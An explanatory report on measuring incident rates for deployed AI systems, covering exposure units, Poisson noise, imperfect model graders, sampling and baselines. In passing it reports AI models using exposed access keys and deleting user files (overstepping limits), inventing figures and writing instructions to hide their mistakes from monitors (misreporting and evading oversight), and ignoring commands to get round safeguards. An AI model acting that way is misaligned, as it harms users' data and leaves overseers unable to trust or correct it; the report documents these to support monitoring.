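# Setting and monitoring target incident rates for deployed AI systems

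## Incidents, exposure and rates

A target incident rate is the maximum rate at which an AI system in use may cause a defined kind of harm, such as wrongful file deletions per million tasks or crashes per million miles. Whoever runs or regulates the system sets the target in advance, then counts incidents and compares the actual rate with the target. Airlines, railways and makers of medical devices have worked with numerical safety targets for decades, but the practice is new for chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, with access to files, a browser or other software). In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed 87 papers. From these, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that best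 practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". One workshop participant said it is often unclear what to monitor and how.

An incident is an event that meets a written definition of harm or dangerous behaviour by an AI system. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, and the incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure over a stated period. If a coding agent deletes files without permission 12 times in 3 million tasks during June, its rate for June is 4 per million tasks. Before counting, someone has to decide what qualifies as an incident, how severe it must be, which unit measures exposure and which dates the count covers. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the system stays the same.

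### Defining the incident

Two public collections supply most of the figures in circulation. Contributors send the AI Incident Database (AIID) mainly news articles, which human editors review. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort a news feed. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two collections' definitions of an incident. The AIID accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD requires that the system's development, use or malfunction led, directly or indirectly, to a harm on a fixed list, and it classes events that could plausibly have led to such a harm as hazards. When the paper was written, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so counting hazards as incidents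 would have raised the incident count by 58%.

The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident also includes misuse by a system's users. Entry 1697, on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in September 2026, concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. A police force auditing its own use of software would want to count that case, but a developer measuring how often its model misbehaves would not.

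A definition of an incident also needs a counting rule. In the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a single entry covers deletions that affected an unstated number of users worldwide. An analyst would count one incident by fault, but perhaps thousands by victim.

A severity class is a band of harm with its own written threshold, and older safety fields usually set a separate rate for each class. Aircraft certification, for instance, sorts failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and tolerates fewer of them as the consequences worsen. Separate rates are useful because a combined rate can hide a rise in severe incidents. If a system caused 1,000 minor and 5 severe incidents in one quarter, then 700 minor and 10 severe in the next with the same amount of use, the combined rate would fall by 29% while the severe rate doubled. AI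 developers also have severity classes internally. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI treated one case, in which agents put a spreadsheet on a public file host, as "P0", its top priority.

### The SORT question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a fixed form of words, which they call a monitoring question, to make these decisions explicit. Its four slots, abbreviated as SORT, are subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), risk event (the thing counted) and timeframe. The question reads: among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?

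Their worked example is chatbots and self-harm. The subjects are conversations between US users and conversational AI systems, and an opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the system encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. This definition counts conversations in which the system responds badly. Counting deaths would require a different definition and give a far smaller number.

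No public source reports how often chatbots reply badly to users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of these "risk events". OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of such planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to their estimates of weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They read OpenAI's published test results as showing that the share of bad replies was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying the conversations by this share month by month gave 2.4 million risk events in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

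So harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3. The rate fell from 60% to 33%, a drop of a little under half. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, though its answer of about 0.55 is right.)

The direction of this result is more believable than its level. OpenAI had measured the replies on conversations chosen for being challenging, so applying those percentages to every conversation about self-harm probably overstates the failures. Many published safety tests have the same problem. In its August update on GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI reported error rates on prompts it had built around cases its models still handled badly, and those rates can't be used to infer a rate in ordinary use. The harm estimate is also just the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure share, so dividing harm by exposure largely cancels the user numbers and leaves OpenAI's own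 test result, averaged over the months. The conclusion therefore holds for Gemini or Character.AI only if their replies improved in step with ChatGPT's. On these assumptions, the failure share was 60% at the start of 2025 and 8% at the end, and no month matched the yearly figure of 33%.

From the two trends Mengesha and colleagues derive four categories:

| Category | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
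|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | rising | rising or flat | urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | falling or flat | rising | continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | rising or flat | falling | protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | falling | falling or flat | continue what is in place |

A case is unclassifiable when the evidence cannot separate the trends. Self-harm was classified as mitigating, but the simulation put only 58.6% on that category, with 9.8% on escalating and 31.6% on unclassifiable, after allowing for error by a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. Because "mitigating" describes only a direction and can sound reassuring, it needs to be reported with the absolute numbers. The estimated number of bad conversations rose by 1.6 million that year.

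### Why raw counts mislead

The number of matching entries in the incident databases rose steeply from 2024 to 2025, although the estimated rate fell. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AIID, and 8 and 77 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD matches, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, two broad entries, one of them based on OpenAI's user statistics, raised the assessed number of harms from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

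A reported count is roughly a product of three quantities:

$$C = r \times E \times p$$

where $r$ is the incident rate, $E$ the exposure and $p$ the probability that an incident, once it has happened, ends up in the record. A rise in $C$ alone cannot be traced to any one of them.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AIID, the best-known series, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. (Editors keep adding cases to past years, so the totals shift.) Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, cited earlier growth in the same series while arguing that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. That may be so, but use grew too. ChatGPT alone went from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December. Nobody has a figure for the growth in AI use as a whole, which is needed to tell whether the rate of incidents rose or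 fell. If use doubled and the share of incidents reported held steady, the rate fell by 22%. If use grew by only a quarter, with the same share reported, the rate rose by 24%.

The reporting probability is no easier to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as a funnel: someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and the database's maintainers must then pick up the report and judge it in scope. If half the cases at each of these six stages get through, one incident in 64 enters the database. If the pass rate at one stage rises from a half to three quarters, for example because of more press attention, the count rises by 50% with no change in harm.

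Counts of misbehaving agents have the same defect. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) cites the Loss of Control Observatory, a UK monitoring project, which recorded more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost double the June number. The observatory collects posts on the social network X, mostly by programmers, and Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* points out that the count depends on what users choose to make public. More agents at work in July, or more people posting about them, would produce the same jump.

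On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of models acting against their instructions or their users' intentions. In one case, a model used access keys it had found exposed online, then invented the earnings figures it had failed to retrieve. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's caution that the reports should not be taken to reflect how often misalignment occurs. Under the framework, employees flag cases and investigators decide which merit disclosure. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* points out that the company need not publish every unusual output.

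One of the six reports did contain a rate. According to Mediafax, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes put instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in the working summaries it used to continue a task. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from that model's training, about eight times the 0.27% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex, however, OpenAI reported only about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. The results don't conflict, because the first covers a single behaviour per summary during training and the second covers a class of severe behaviours across a set of tasks. A target set for one would therefore be of little use for judging the other.

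### Finding the exposure

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls missing exposure data the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. Santoro advised a joint project of the AIID, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact, organisations to which Mengesha and several co-authors belong, so the two works are not independent. The argument is still well enough supported with only one of them.

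Exposure is unusually well recorded for driverless cars. Companies log every mile and US regulators require crash reports, so anyone can calculate crashes per million miles for an operator such as Waymo. For deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people), it isn't even clear what to log. The exposure might be the number of fakes generated, the number of people who see them or the number of situations in which one could do damage, and no registry covers any of these. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify deepfake scams and cyberattacks but found both unclassifiable, since attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed ones go unreported.

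The rate of discrimination by hiring software is also hard to calculate. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but calculating a rate requires the number of individual decisions the software shaped. Employers do not have to disclose that number, and vendors do not report it.

Hospitals have plenty of records, but choosing a unit of exposure is difficult. Santoro lists three candidates: every output of the model, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician sees, so dividing the same harms by outputs instead of stays can make the rate hundreds of times lower.

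Had the choice of unit only rescaled every rate by the same factor, it would be a matter of taste. It can also reverse a ranking. Here are two imaginary chatbots over the same month:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Messages | 10 million | 4 million |
| Conversations | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Users | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents per million messages | **10** | 20 |
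| Incidents per million conversations | 200 | **80** |
| Incidents per million users | **1,000** | 1,600 |

System A has a lower incident rate than system B per message, a higher rate per conversation, and a lower rate per user. All six rates are correct, but the ranking changes because A's users hold long conversations while B's users return often for short ones.

An agent's incident rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per task. If each action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, independently of the others, a task of 50 actions has a 0.5% chance of at least one, and a task of 500 actions has a 4.9% chance. As customers assign longer tasks, the rate per task rises even if the rate per action stays the same. The rate per task is more useful to a customer deciding whether to delegate a job, while the rate per action is more useful to an engineer looking for a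 regression in the model. If a developer switches between them without saying so, its results can no longer be meaningfully compared with the target.

### The Poisson model

Even with every definition settled, a count of rare events jumps about by chance. The simplest description of that chance is the Poisson distribution. If the rate is $r$ and the exposure is $E$, the expected count is $\mu = rE$, and the probability of observing exactly $k$ incidents is

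$$P(N = k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\,\mu^{k}}{k!}$$

Suppose a chatbot makes a serious error in 2 of every million conversations and has 1.5 million conversations a month. The expected number of incidents a month is then $\mu = 3$. The formula gives a 22% chance of exactly three incidents, a 5% chance of none, and an 8.4% chance of six or more. Even if the error rate stays constant, about one month in twelve will have at least twice the expected number of incidents.

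A Poisson count with mean $\mu$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\mu}$, so its noise relative to the mean shrinks as the expected count grows. The standard deviation is 58% of the mean when 3 incidents are expected and about 6% when 300 are expected. This is the main reason targets for common, mild failures are much easier to monitor than targets for rare, severe ones.

The Poisson model assumes that the rate per unit of exposure stays constant during the period, that each unit has only a small chance of an incident, and that one incident doesn't change the chance of another. Some conversations are far riskier than others, but the total number of incidents is still close to Poisson as long as conversations go wrong independently and the mix of conversations stays the same.

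Incident counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts when many incidents share a cause. A faulty update can delete files for hundreds of users in an afternoon, and a trick for getting round a chatbot's safeguards can spread online overnight. Suppose a system averages 100 incidents a month, always in batches of ten from a single fault. If the faults are independent, their monthly number averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3.2. The incident count then has a standard deviation of 32, whereas the Poisson formula applied to incidents would give 10. An analyst who ignores the batching will mistake ordinary months for alarming ones. Counting faults instead of affected users makes the Poisson model fit again, but it gives a fault that affected ten thousand people the same weight as one that affected a single person.

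## Measuring a rare rate with imperfect graders

The calculations so far assume that someone knows which conversations contained an incident, but nobody could read enough of a large chatbot's traffic to find out. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. A developer instead draws a random sample, has a grader (a model or person) label each output as an incident or not, and uses the labels to estimate the rate for all traffic. When incidents are rare, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the actual incidents.

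### Random sampling on social platforms

Social media companies have estimated rare rates this way for years. Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that showed something against its rules. Reviewers label a random sample of views to produce the estimate. Facebook (2019) compared the method to sampling air to estimate the concentration of a pollutant. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar measure for YouTube, the Violative View Rate. Both measures count views rather than posts because a violating post may reach nobody or a million people.

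Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 (95% interval). Simple random sampling would take roughly a million labelled views to produce an interval that narrow. For some violations, Meta therefore samples more heavily where they are more likely, and an analyst must then reweight the results to match the real mix of views. For the rarest violations, Meta finds too few cases to estimate a rate and publishes only an upper limit.

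Human reviewers also make errors. Meta may have two people review a sample, with a third to settle disagreements, but better labelling can itself change the measured rate. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. In the same document, Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. Facebook's nudity figure then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to better enforcement. If Meta introduced the new tools on schedule, the two figures came from different graders, and that change could account for part of the fall.

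In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the outside accounting firm EY found the enforcement figures for late 2021 fairly stated under Meta's specified criteria. Under those criteria, the prevalence figures cover more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram but exclude private messages.

Reading samples by hand becomes impractical at lower rates. If a chatbot causes 10 incidents per 100,000 conversations, a reviewer must read an average of 10,000 conversations to find one incident, and a million to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Developers therefore use language models as graders. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to label about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Platforms are also moving to model grading.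 *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that produces daily estimates from a model's labels and checks them against a reference set.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan-Gladen correction

A grader's sensitivity is the share of true incidents it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-incidents it leaves unflagged. A grader with 99.9% specificity wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations.

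Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $p$ the flagged rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. Flags come from incidents that the grader catches and from harmless conversations that it flags by mistake:

$$p = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta) = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\theta + (1 - Sp)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

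$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same formula for language models that grade other models. The formula requires $Se + Sp$ to exceed 1, which means the grader flags a larger share of incidents than of non-incidents.

Suppose the true incident rate is 10 per 100,000 conversations, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The first row of the table shows the resulting flags, and each other row changes one condition.

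| Per 100,000 conversations | True incidents | Correct flags | False flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 9.0 | 100.0 | 109.0 |
| True rate halves | 5 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 104.5 |
| Specificity falls to 99.8% | 10 | 9.0 | 200.0 | 209.0 |

At the starting point, 92% of the flags are wrong. Halving the true rate lowers the flagged rate only from 109 to about 104 per 100,000 conversations. In a sample of a million conversations, that is 45 fewer flags out of 1,090, and chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of 33. If specificity falls by a tenth of a percentage point, the flagged rate nearly doubles with no change in the chatbot's behaviour.

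With the correct sensitivity and specificity, the correction recovers the true rate: $(0.00109 + 0.999 - 1)/0.899$ is 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000. When incidents are rare, an error in the specificity distorts the result far more than an error in the sensitivity. If the specificity has fallen to 99.8% and the analyst still uses 99.9%, the corrected rate is 121 per 100,000, about twelve times the true rate. If instead the sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80% and the analyst still uses 90%, the corrected rate is 8.9 per 100,000.

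The estimate can also be negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, when the flagged rate is below the assumed false-positive rate (one minus the specificity). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, but a zero obtained this way is weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

Imperfect graders cause much less trouble when the event is common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a classifier flagged security flaws in 26.1% of the skills it checked, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity 94.2%, far worse than in the example above, but correcting for its errors moved the estimate only to 26.5% because the missed flaws and false flags almost cancelled out.

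### Uncertainty in the grader's error rates

Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity too, usually from a calibration set of conversations labelled by both people and the grader. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the interval for the corrected rate. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{Se + Sp - 1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}$$

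where $n$ is the number of conversations graded, $m_0$ the number of non-incidents in the calibration set and $m_1$ the number of incidents in it.

The earlier example had a million graded conversations and a calibration set of 10,000 non-incidents and 200 incidents. An analyst who treats the grader's error rates as exact would report 10 per 100,000, plus or minus 7. The full formula gives plus or minus 69. About 99% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty in specificity, which grading more traffic does not reduce. People would have to label about 1.9 million harmless conversations to bring that term alone down to plus or minus 5.

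Calibration takes few human-labelled answers when the outcome is common. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the grader gives a positive label to 30% of answers, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. An interval that wide would be useless for measuring a rate of 10 per 100,000, or 0.01%.

The calibration set needs the same kinds of incidents and non-incidents as real traffic, but not the same share of incidents, because it measures the two error rates separately. A new model may, for example, write in a style that triggers more false flags, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one calibration between models by default. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can reverse their order.

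### Two-stage sampling

Reading the flagged conversations is a far better use of human time than trying to pin down the specificity. In two-stage sampling, the grader first sorts the traffic, and people then review the flagged cases together with a random share of the unflagged ones. Each incident found counts for the number of conversations that its sample represents:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{N_f}{n_f}\,x_f + \frac{N_u}{n_u}\,x_u\right)$$

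Here $N$ is the total number of conversations, $N_f$ and $N_u$ are the numbers flagged and unflagged, $n_f$ and $n_u$ are the numbers that people read from each group, and $x_f$ and $x_u$ are the numbers of incidents they find in each.

In a million conversations with 100 true incidents, the grader from the example raises 1,090 flags. Reviewers read all of them and confirm 90 incidents. The other 10 incidents are among the 998,910 unflagged conversations, of which reviewers read 20,000. There is an 82% chance that they find none, which gives an estimate of 90 incidents. If they find one, it represents about 50 missed incidents, and the estimate rises to 140. Finding none in 20,000 is compatible with up to about 150 missed incidents, so the analyst can report a range of 90 to 240, or 9 to 24 per 100,000. That is much narrower than plus or minus 69, and it requires reading about 21,000 conversations.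 If the specificity falls to 99.8%, reviewers have a thousand more false alarms to read, but the estimate doesn't change.

The method depends on accurate reviewers, especially for the unflagged sample. A reviewer who wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless conversations as an incident will report two false incidents in that sample. Because the sample is scaled up, those two add about 100 incidents to the estimate, roughly doubling it. Reading every apparent incident a second time takes little effort and guards against this error.

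Skipping the unflagged sample is even riskier. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using program-generated test conversations. The automated quality check failed none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Anyone who read only the failed conversations would have found none of these defects. The correction formula doesn't help either, because a check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, which makes the formula zero divided by zero.

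Part of the cause was how problems were scored and counted. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model used as a grader had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the problems with carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The automated check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. Sensitivity should therefore be measured for the whole process from conversation to count, since testing the grading model alone would have suggested a much higher figure.

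Privacy limits how much people can read, so *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used models for both stages of grading. The study searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of the rest. The study found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations.

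In validation, the screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so missed cases alone may make the published rates about a tenth too low. The stronger model came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard for counting severe cases, because rating a moderate case as severe still meets it. The study's intervals account for sampling error but not for errors by the screen or the stronger model.

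### OpenAI's estimates for mental health

The best-known rates of this kind appeared on 27 October 2025 in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

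In the suicide row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Platformer calculated from the percentages that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, about 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal intent. Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% for suicidal planning to estimate exposure, and the other shares also measure exposure.

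OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty, writing that "even small differences in how we measure them can have a significant impact" and that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. In a footnote, it described the trade-off between catching more of the relevant conversations and raising more false alarms, and compared it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The worked example above has the same true rate, and 92% of the flags in it were wrong.

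OpenAI gave no interval, sensitivity or specificity with these shares, so readers can't correct them. If its system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 3,000, nearly half of the 0.07% would be false alarms. A share of users is especially prone to false alarms because each user sends many messages. If one flagged message is enough to flag a user, and each user sends 100 messages a week, a grader that wrongly flags one message in 100,000 will wrongly flag about 0.1% of users each week.

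Even clinicians' judgments are an uncertain standard. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The cases were serious and probably harder to judge than average, but measuring a grader's specificity to a tenth of a percentage point means little if the experts disagree on about a quarter of the answers.

OpenAI's later figures measure different things. The February 2026 update gave no new prevalence estimates. Williams and colleagues then published rates of bad replies in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 was in use. Per 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns, they counted 3.7 with unsafe help on self-harm, 5.2 that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 32.1 that encouraged unhealthy dependence. The rates for GPT-5.2 had been 5.1, 3.5 and 12.6, so the dependence rate had risen to about two and a half times its earlier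 level. In October 2026 Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported another test score, with OpenAI's newer models following its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm.

The rates from Williams and colleagues are much closer to what a target requires, but they are raw grader outputs. The self-harm grader's flagged rate was 3.7 per 100,000, and false flags can't exceed total flags, so its specificity on this traffic must have been at least about 99.996%. All the flags could still be false in principle. A sample of 700,000 turns, roughly the number OpenAI collected for GPT-5.4, would contain only about 26 flags, few enough for clinicians to read in a day. The number of missed cases would still be unknown.

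The sample also left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well prefer temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, and correcting for grader error cannot give the rate in conversations that were never sampled.

Comparisons between companies would also need shared categories. According to epocrates, a medical information service, McBain and colleagues proposed a scheme in August 2026 that separates crisis conversations, requests for help framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional use.

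### Harms that leave no trace in a transcript

Some harms happen after the conversation ends. A user may act on bad advice, or an attacker may exploit insecure code that a chatbot wrote months earlier. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for evidence that users had been harmed, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted for them. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had acted on false beliefs, and in 0.018%, they found signs that users had taken actions they later regretted or that went against their values. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

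The Rogan-Gladen correction can't account for harms that aren't visible in the transcript. Developers measure a grader's sensitivity against human labels of the same transcripts, and the human reviewers can't see what happened afterwards either. If only one harm in five is visible in the transcript, a grader that catches 90% of the visible harms catches 18% of all harms, but its measured sensitivity is still 90%.

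Medicine has the same problem with simpler systems. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that the true outcomes needed to check a diagnostic model are often late, expensive or unavailable. A hospital can at least look up what later happened to a patient, but a chatbot developer usually has no such record. A target based on transcripts can therefore cover only what the system visibly did. Estimating the harm that followed takes other evidence, such as user surveys, insurance claims or medical records.

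## Baselines: what a rate is compared with

On its own, an incident rate of 10 per 100,000 conversations doesn't show whether a system is getting safer, or whether anyone should be using it. Both judgments need a second rate to compare it with, the baseline. Developers and regulators have four main choices, and each supports a different decision:

| Baseline | What it can justify | Where it fails |
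|---|---|---|
| The system's own past rate | Saying that a system in use is getting better or worse | A short or unusual past period distorts it |
| The previous version's rate | Keeping or withdrawing a new version | The old version may have been bad, and use may change along with the version |
| The rate for people or older technology | Letting the system take over a task | Records of human performance differ in definitions, places and conditions |
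| A forecast made before release | Trusting the developer's picture of how the system behaves in use | An accurate forecast can predict a bad rate |

### The system's own past rate

The previous quarter's rate is the easiest baseline to use because the developer can keep the same definition, grader and unit of exposure. The comparison shows only whether the rate is rising or falling, so it would not reveal a problem in a chatbot that gives dangerous advice at a steady rate.

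The developer has to choose a window, the past period that supplies the baseline. The number of incidents in the window matters most. Under the Poisson model, a baseline built on $N$ incidents has a 95% range of roughly a factor of $e^{1.96/\sqrt{N}}$ in either direction. The last column of the table shows how long a system with 3 incidents a month takes to produce $N$ incidents.

| Incidents in the window | 95% range, as a factor up or down | Window at 3 incidents a month |
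|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 3 months |
| 25 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| 100 | 1.2 | nearly 3 years |
| 400 | 1.1 | 11 years |

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had so few crashes in its early years that its yearly rates varied widely. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports rates of 3.05 per million miles in 2021, 0 in 2022, 1.75 in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, counting only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. The 2021 rate is based on a single crash, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.08 to 17. The 2024 rate is 61% lower than a 2021 baseline but higher than a 2022 baseline, which is zero. Even the fall from 2023 to 2024 could be due to chance. Of the 63 crashes in those two years, 16 occurred in 2023, when a constant rate would have produced about 12.

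A longer window gives a more precise baseline, but the gain soon becomes small because the current period has its own noise. If the current period has 25 incidents, a baseline with 25 incidents leaves the ratio between the two rates uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. A baseline with 100 incidents reduces that to 1.55, and one with 1,000 only to 1.5. A sensible rule of thumb is therefore to use a window with about four times as many incidents as each later period. The window should also cover whole weeks, or a whole year if use is seasonal, so that the mix of users is similar.

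The rule assumes that the system stays the same for that long, and chatbots often don't. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.1 conversations from only four weeks, 12 November to 9 December 2025, and their sample from its successor begins two days later. They used long stretches of past traffic to forecast rates, then concluded that using only the most recent traffic might have worked better, because rates also changed while a single model was in use. If a developer has only four weeks of comparable data, a short window with a wide interval is better than a long one that mixes several models.

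### Regression to the mean

The timing of the baseline window can be as misleading as its length. Suppose a chatbot's true average stays at 3 serious errors a month. Its developer orders a fix after any month with six or more errors and uses that month as the baseline. Such months average 6.6 errors, while the months that follow still average 3. Errors therefore appear to fall by 55% on average, even though the fix does nothing, and there is a 92% chance that the next month will have fewer than six. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the average.

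Picking the worst of several categories has the same effect. If a developer tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, each with a constant average of 10 incidents a month, the highest of the 20 counts will typically be about 16. The team that works on that category can expect an apparent improvement of nearly 40% the next month, even if it changes nothing.

The developer can largely avoid the error by choosing the window before looking at the data, or by leaving out the month that prompted the fix. A long window also reduces the error. Averaged with eleven ordinary months, the bad month raises the baseline only to 3.3, and the false improvement shrinks to 9%. The most reliable solution is to apply the fix to a random half of the traffic at first. After an unlucky month, the rate would return to normal in both halves even without the fix, so any lasting difference between them comes from the fix.

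### The previous version's rate

When a new model replaces an old one, comparing their incident rates shows whether the replacement made things worse. The comparison can justify keeping or withdrawing the new model, but it can't show that either model is good enough. If the old model was bad, the new one will look better than it is.

Whether a model's incident rate looks like an improvement can depend on which earlier model it is compared with, as in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Williams and colleagues counted replies with abusive, demeaning or violent content aimed at protected groups. Their grader flagged 11.4 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's rate was 53% lower than GPT-5.1's but 56% higher than GPT-5's. GPT-5.4's rate was more than double GPT-5.2's but close to GPT-5.1's.

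Small increases can also accumulate. If a developer accepts each new version as long as its incident rate is no more than 10% above the previous version's, five releases can raise the rate by 61% without breaking the rule. The developer can detect this drift by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

A before-and-after comparison also mixes the new model's effect with the effects of everything else that changed around the release date. Users may make different requests, and the developer may change the instructions included in every conversation. Williams and colleagues warn that such updates affect their own comparisons. A developer can remove most of this problem by running both versions at the same time and assigning users to them at random.

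### The rate for people doing the same task

A comparison with people can justify letting a system take over work that people now do. The most developed comparison is for driverless taxis. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares human drivers with its own cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel through June 2026. The cars drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The previous update, Waymo's *From the road* (2026), covered about 220 million miles.

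#### Definitions and units

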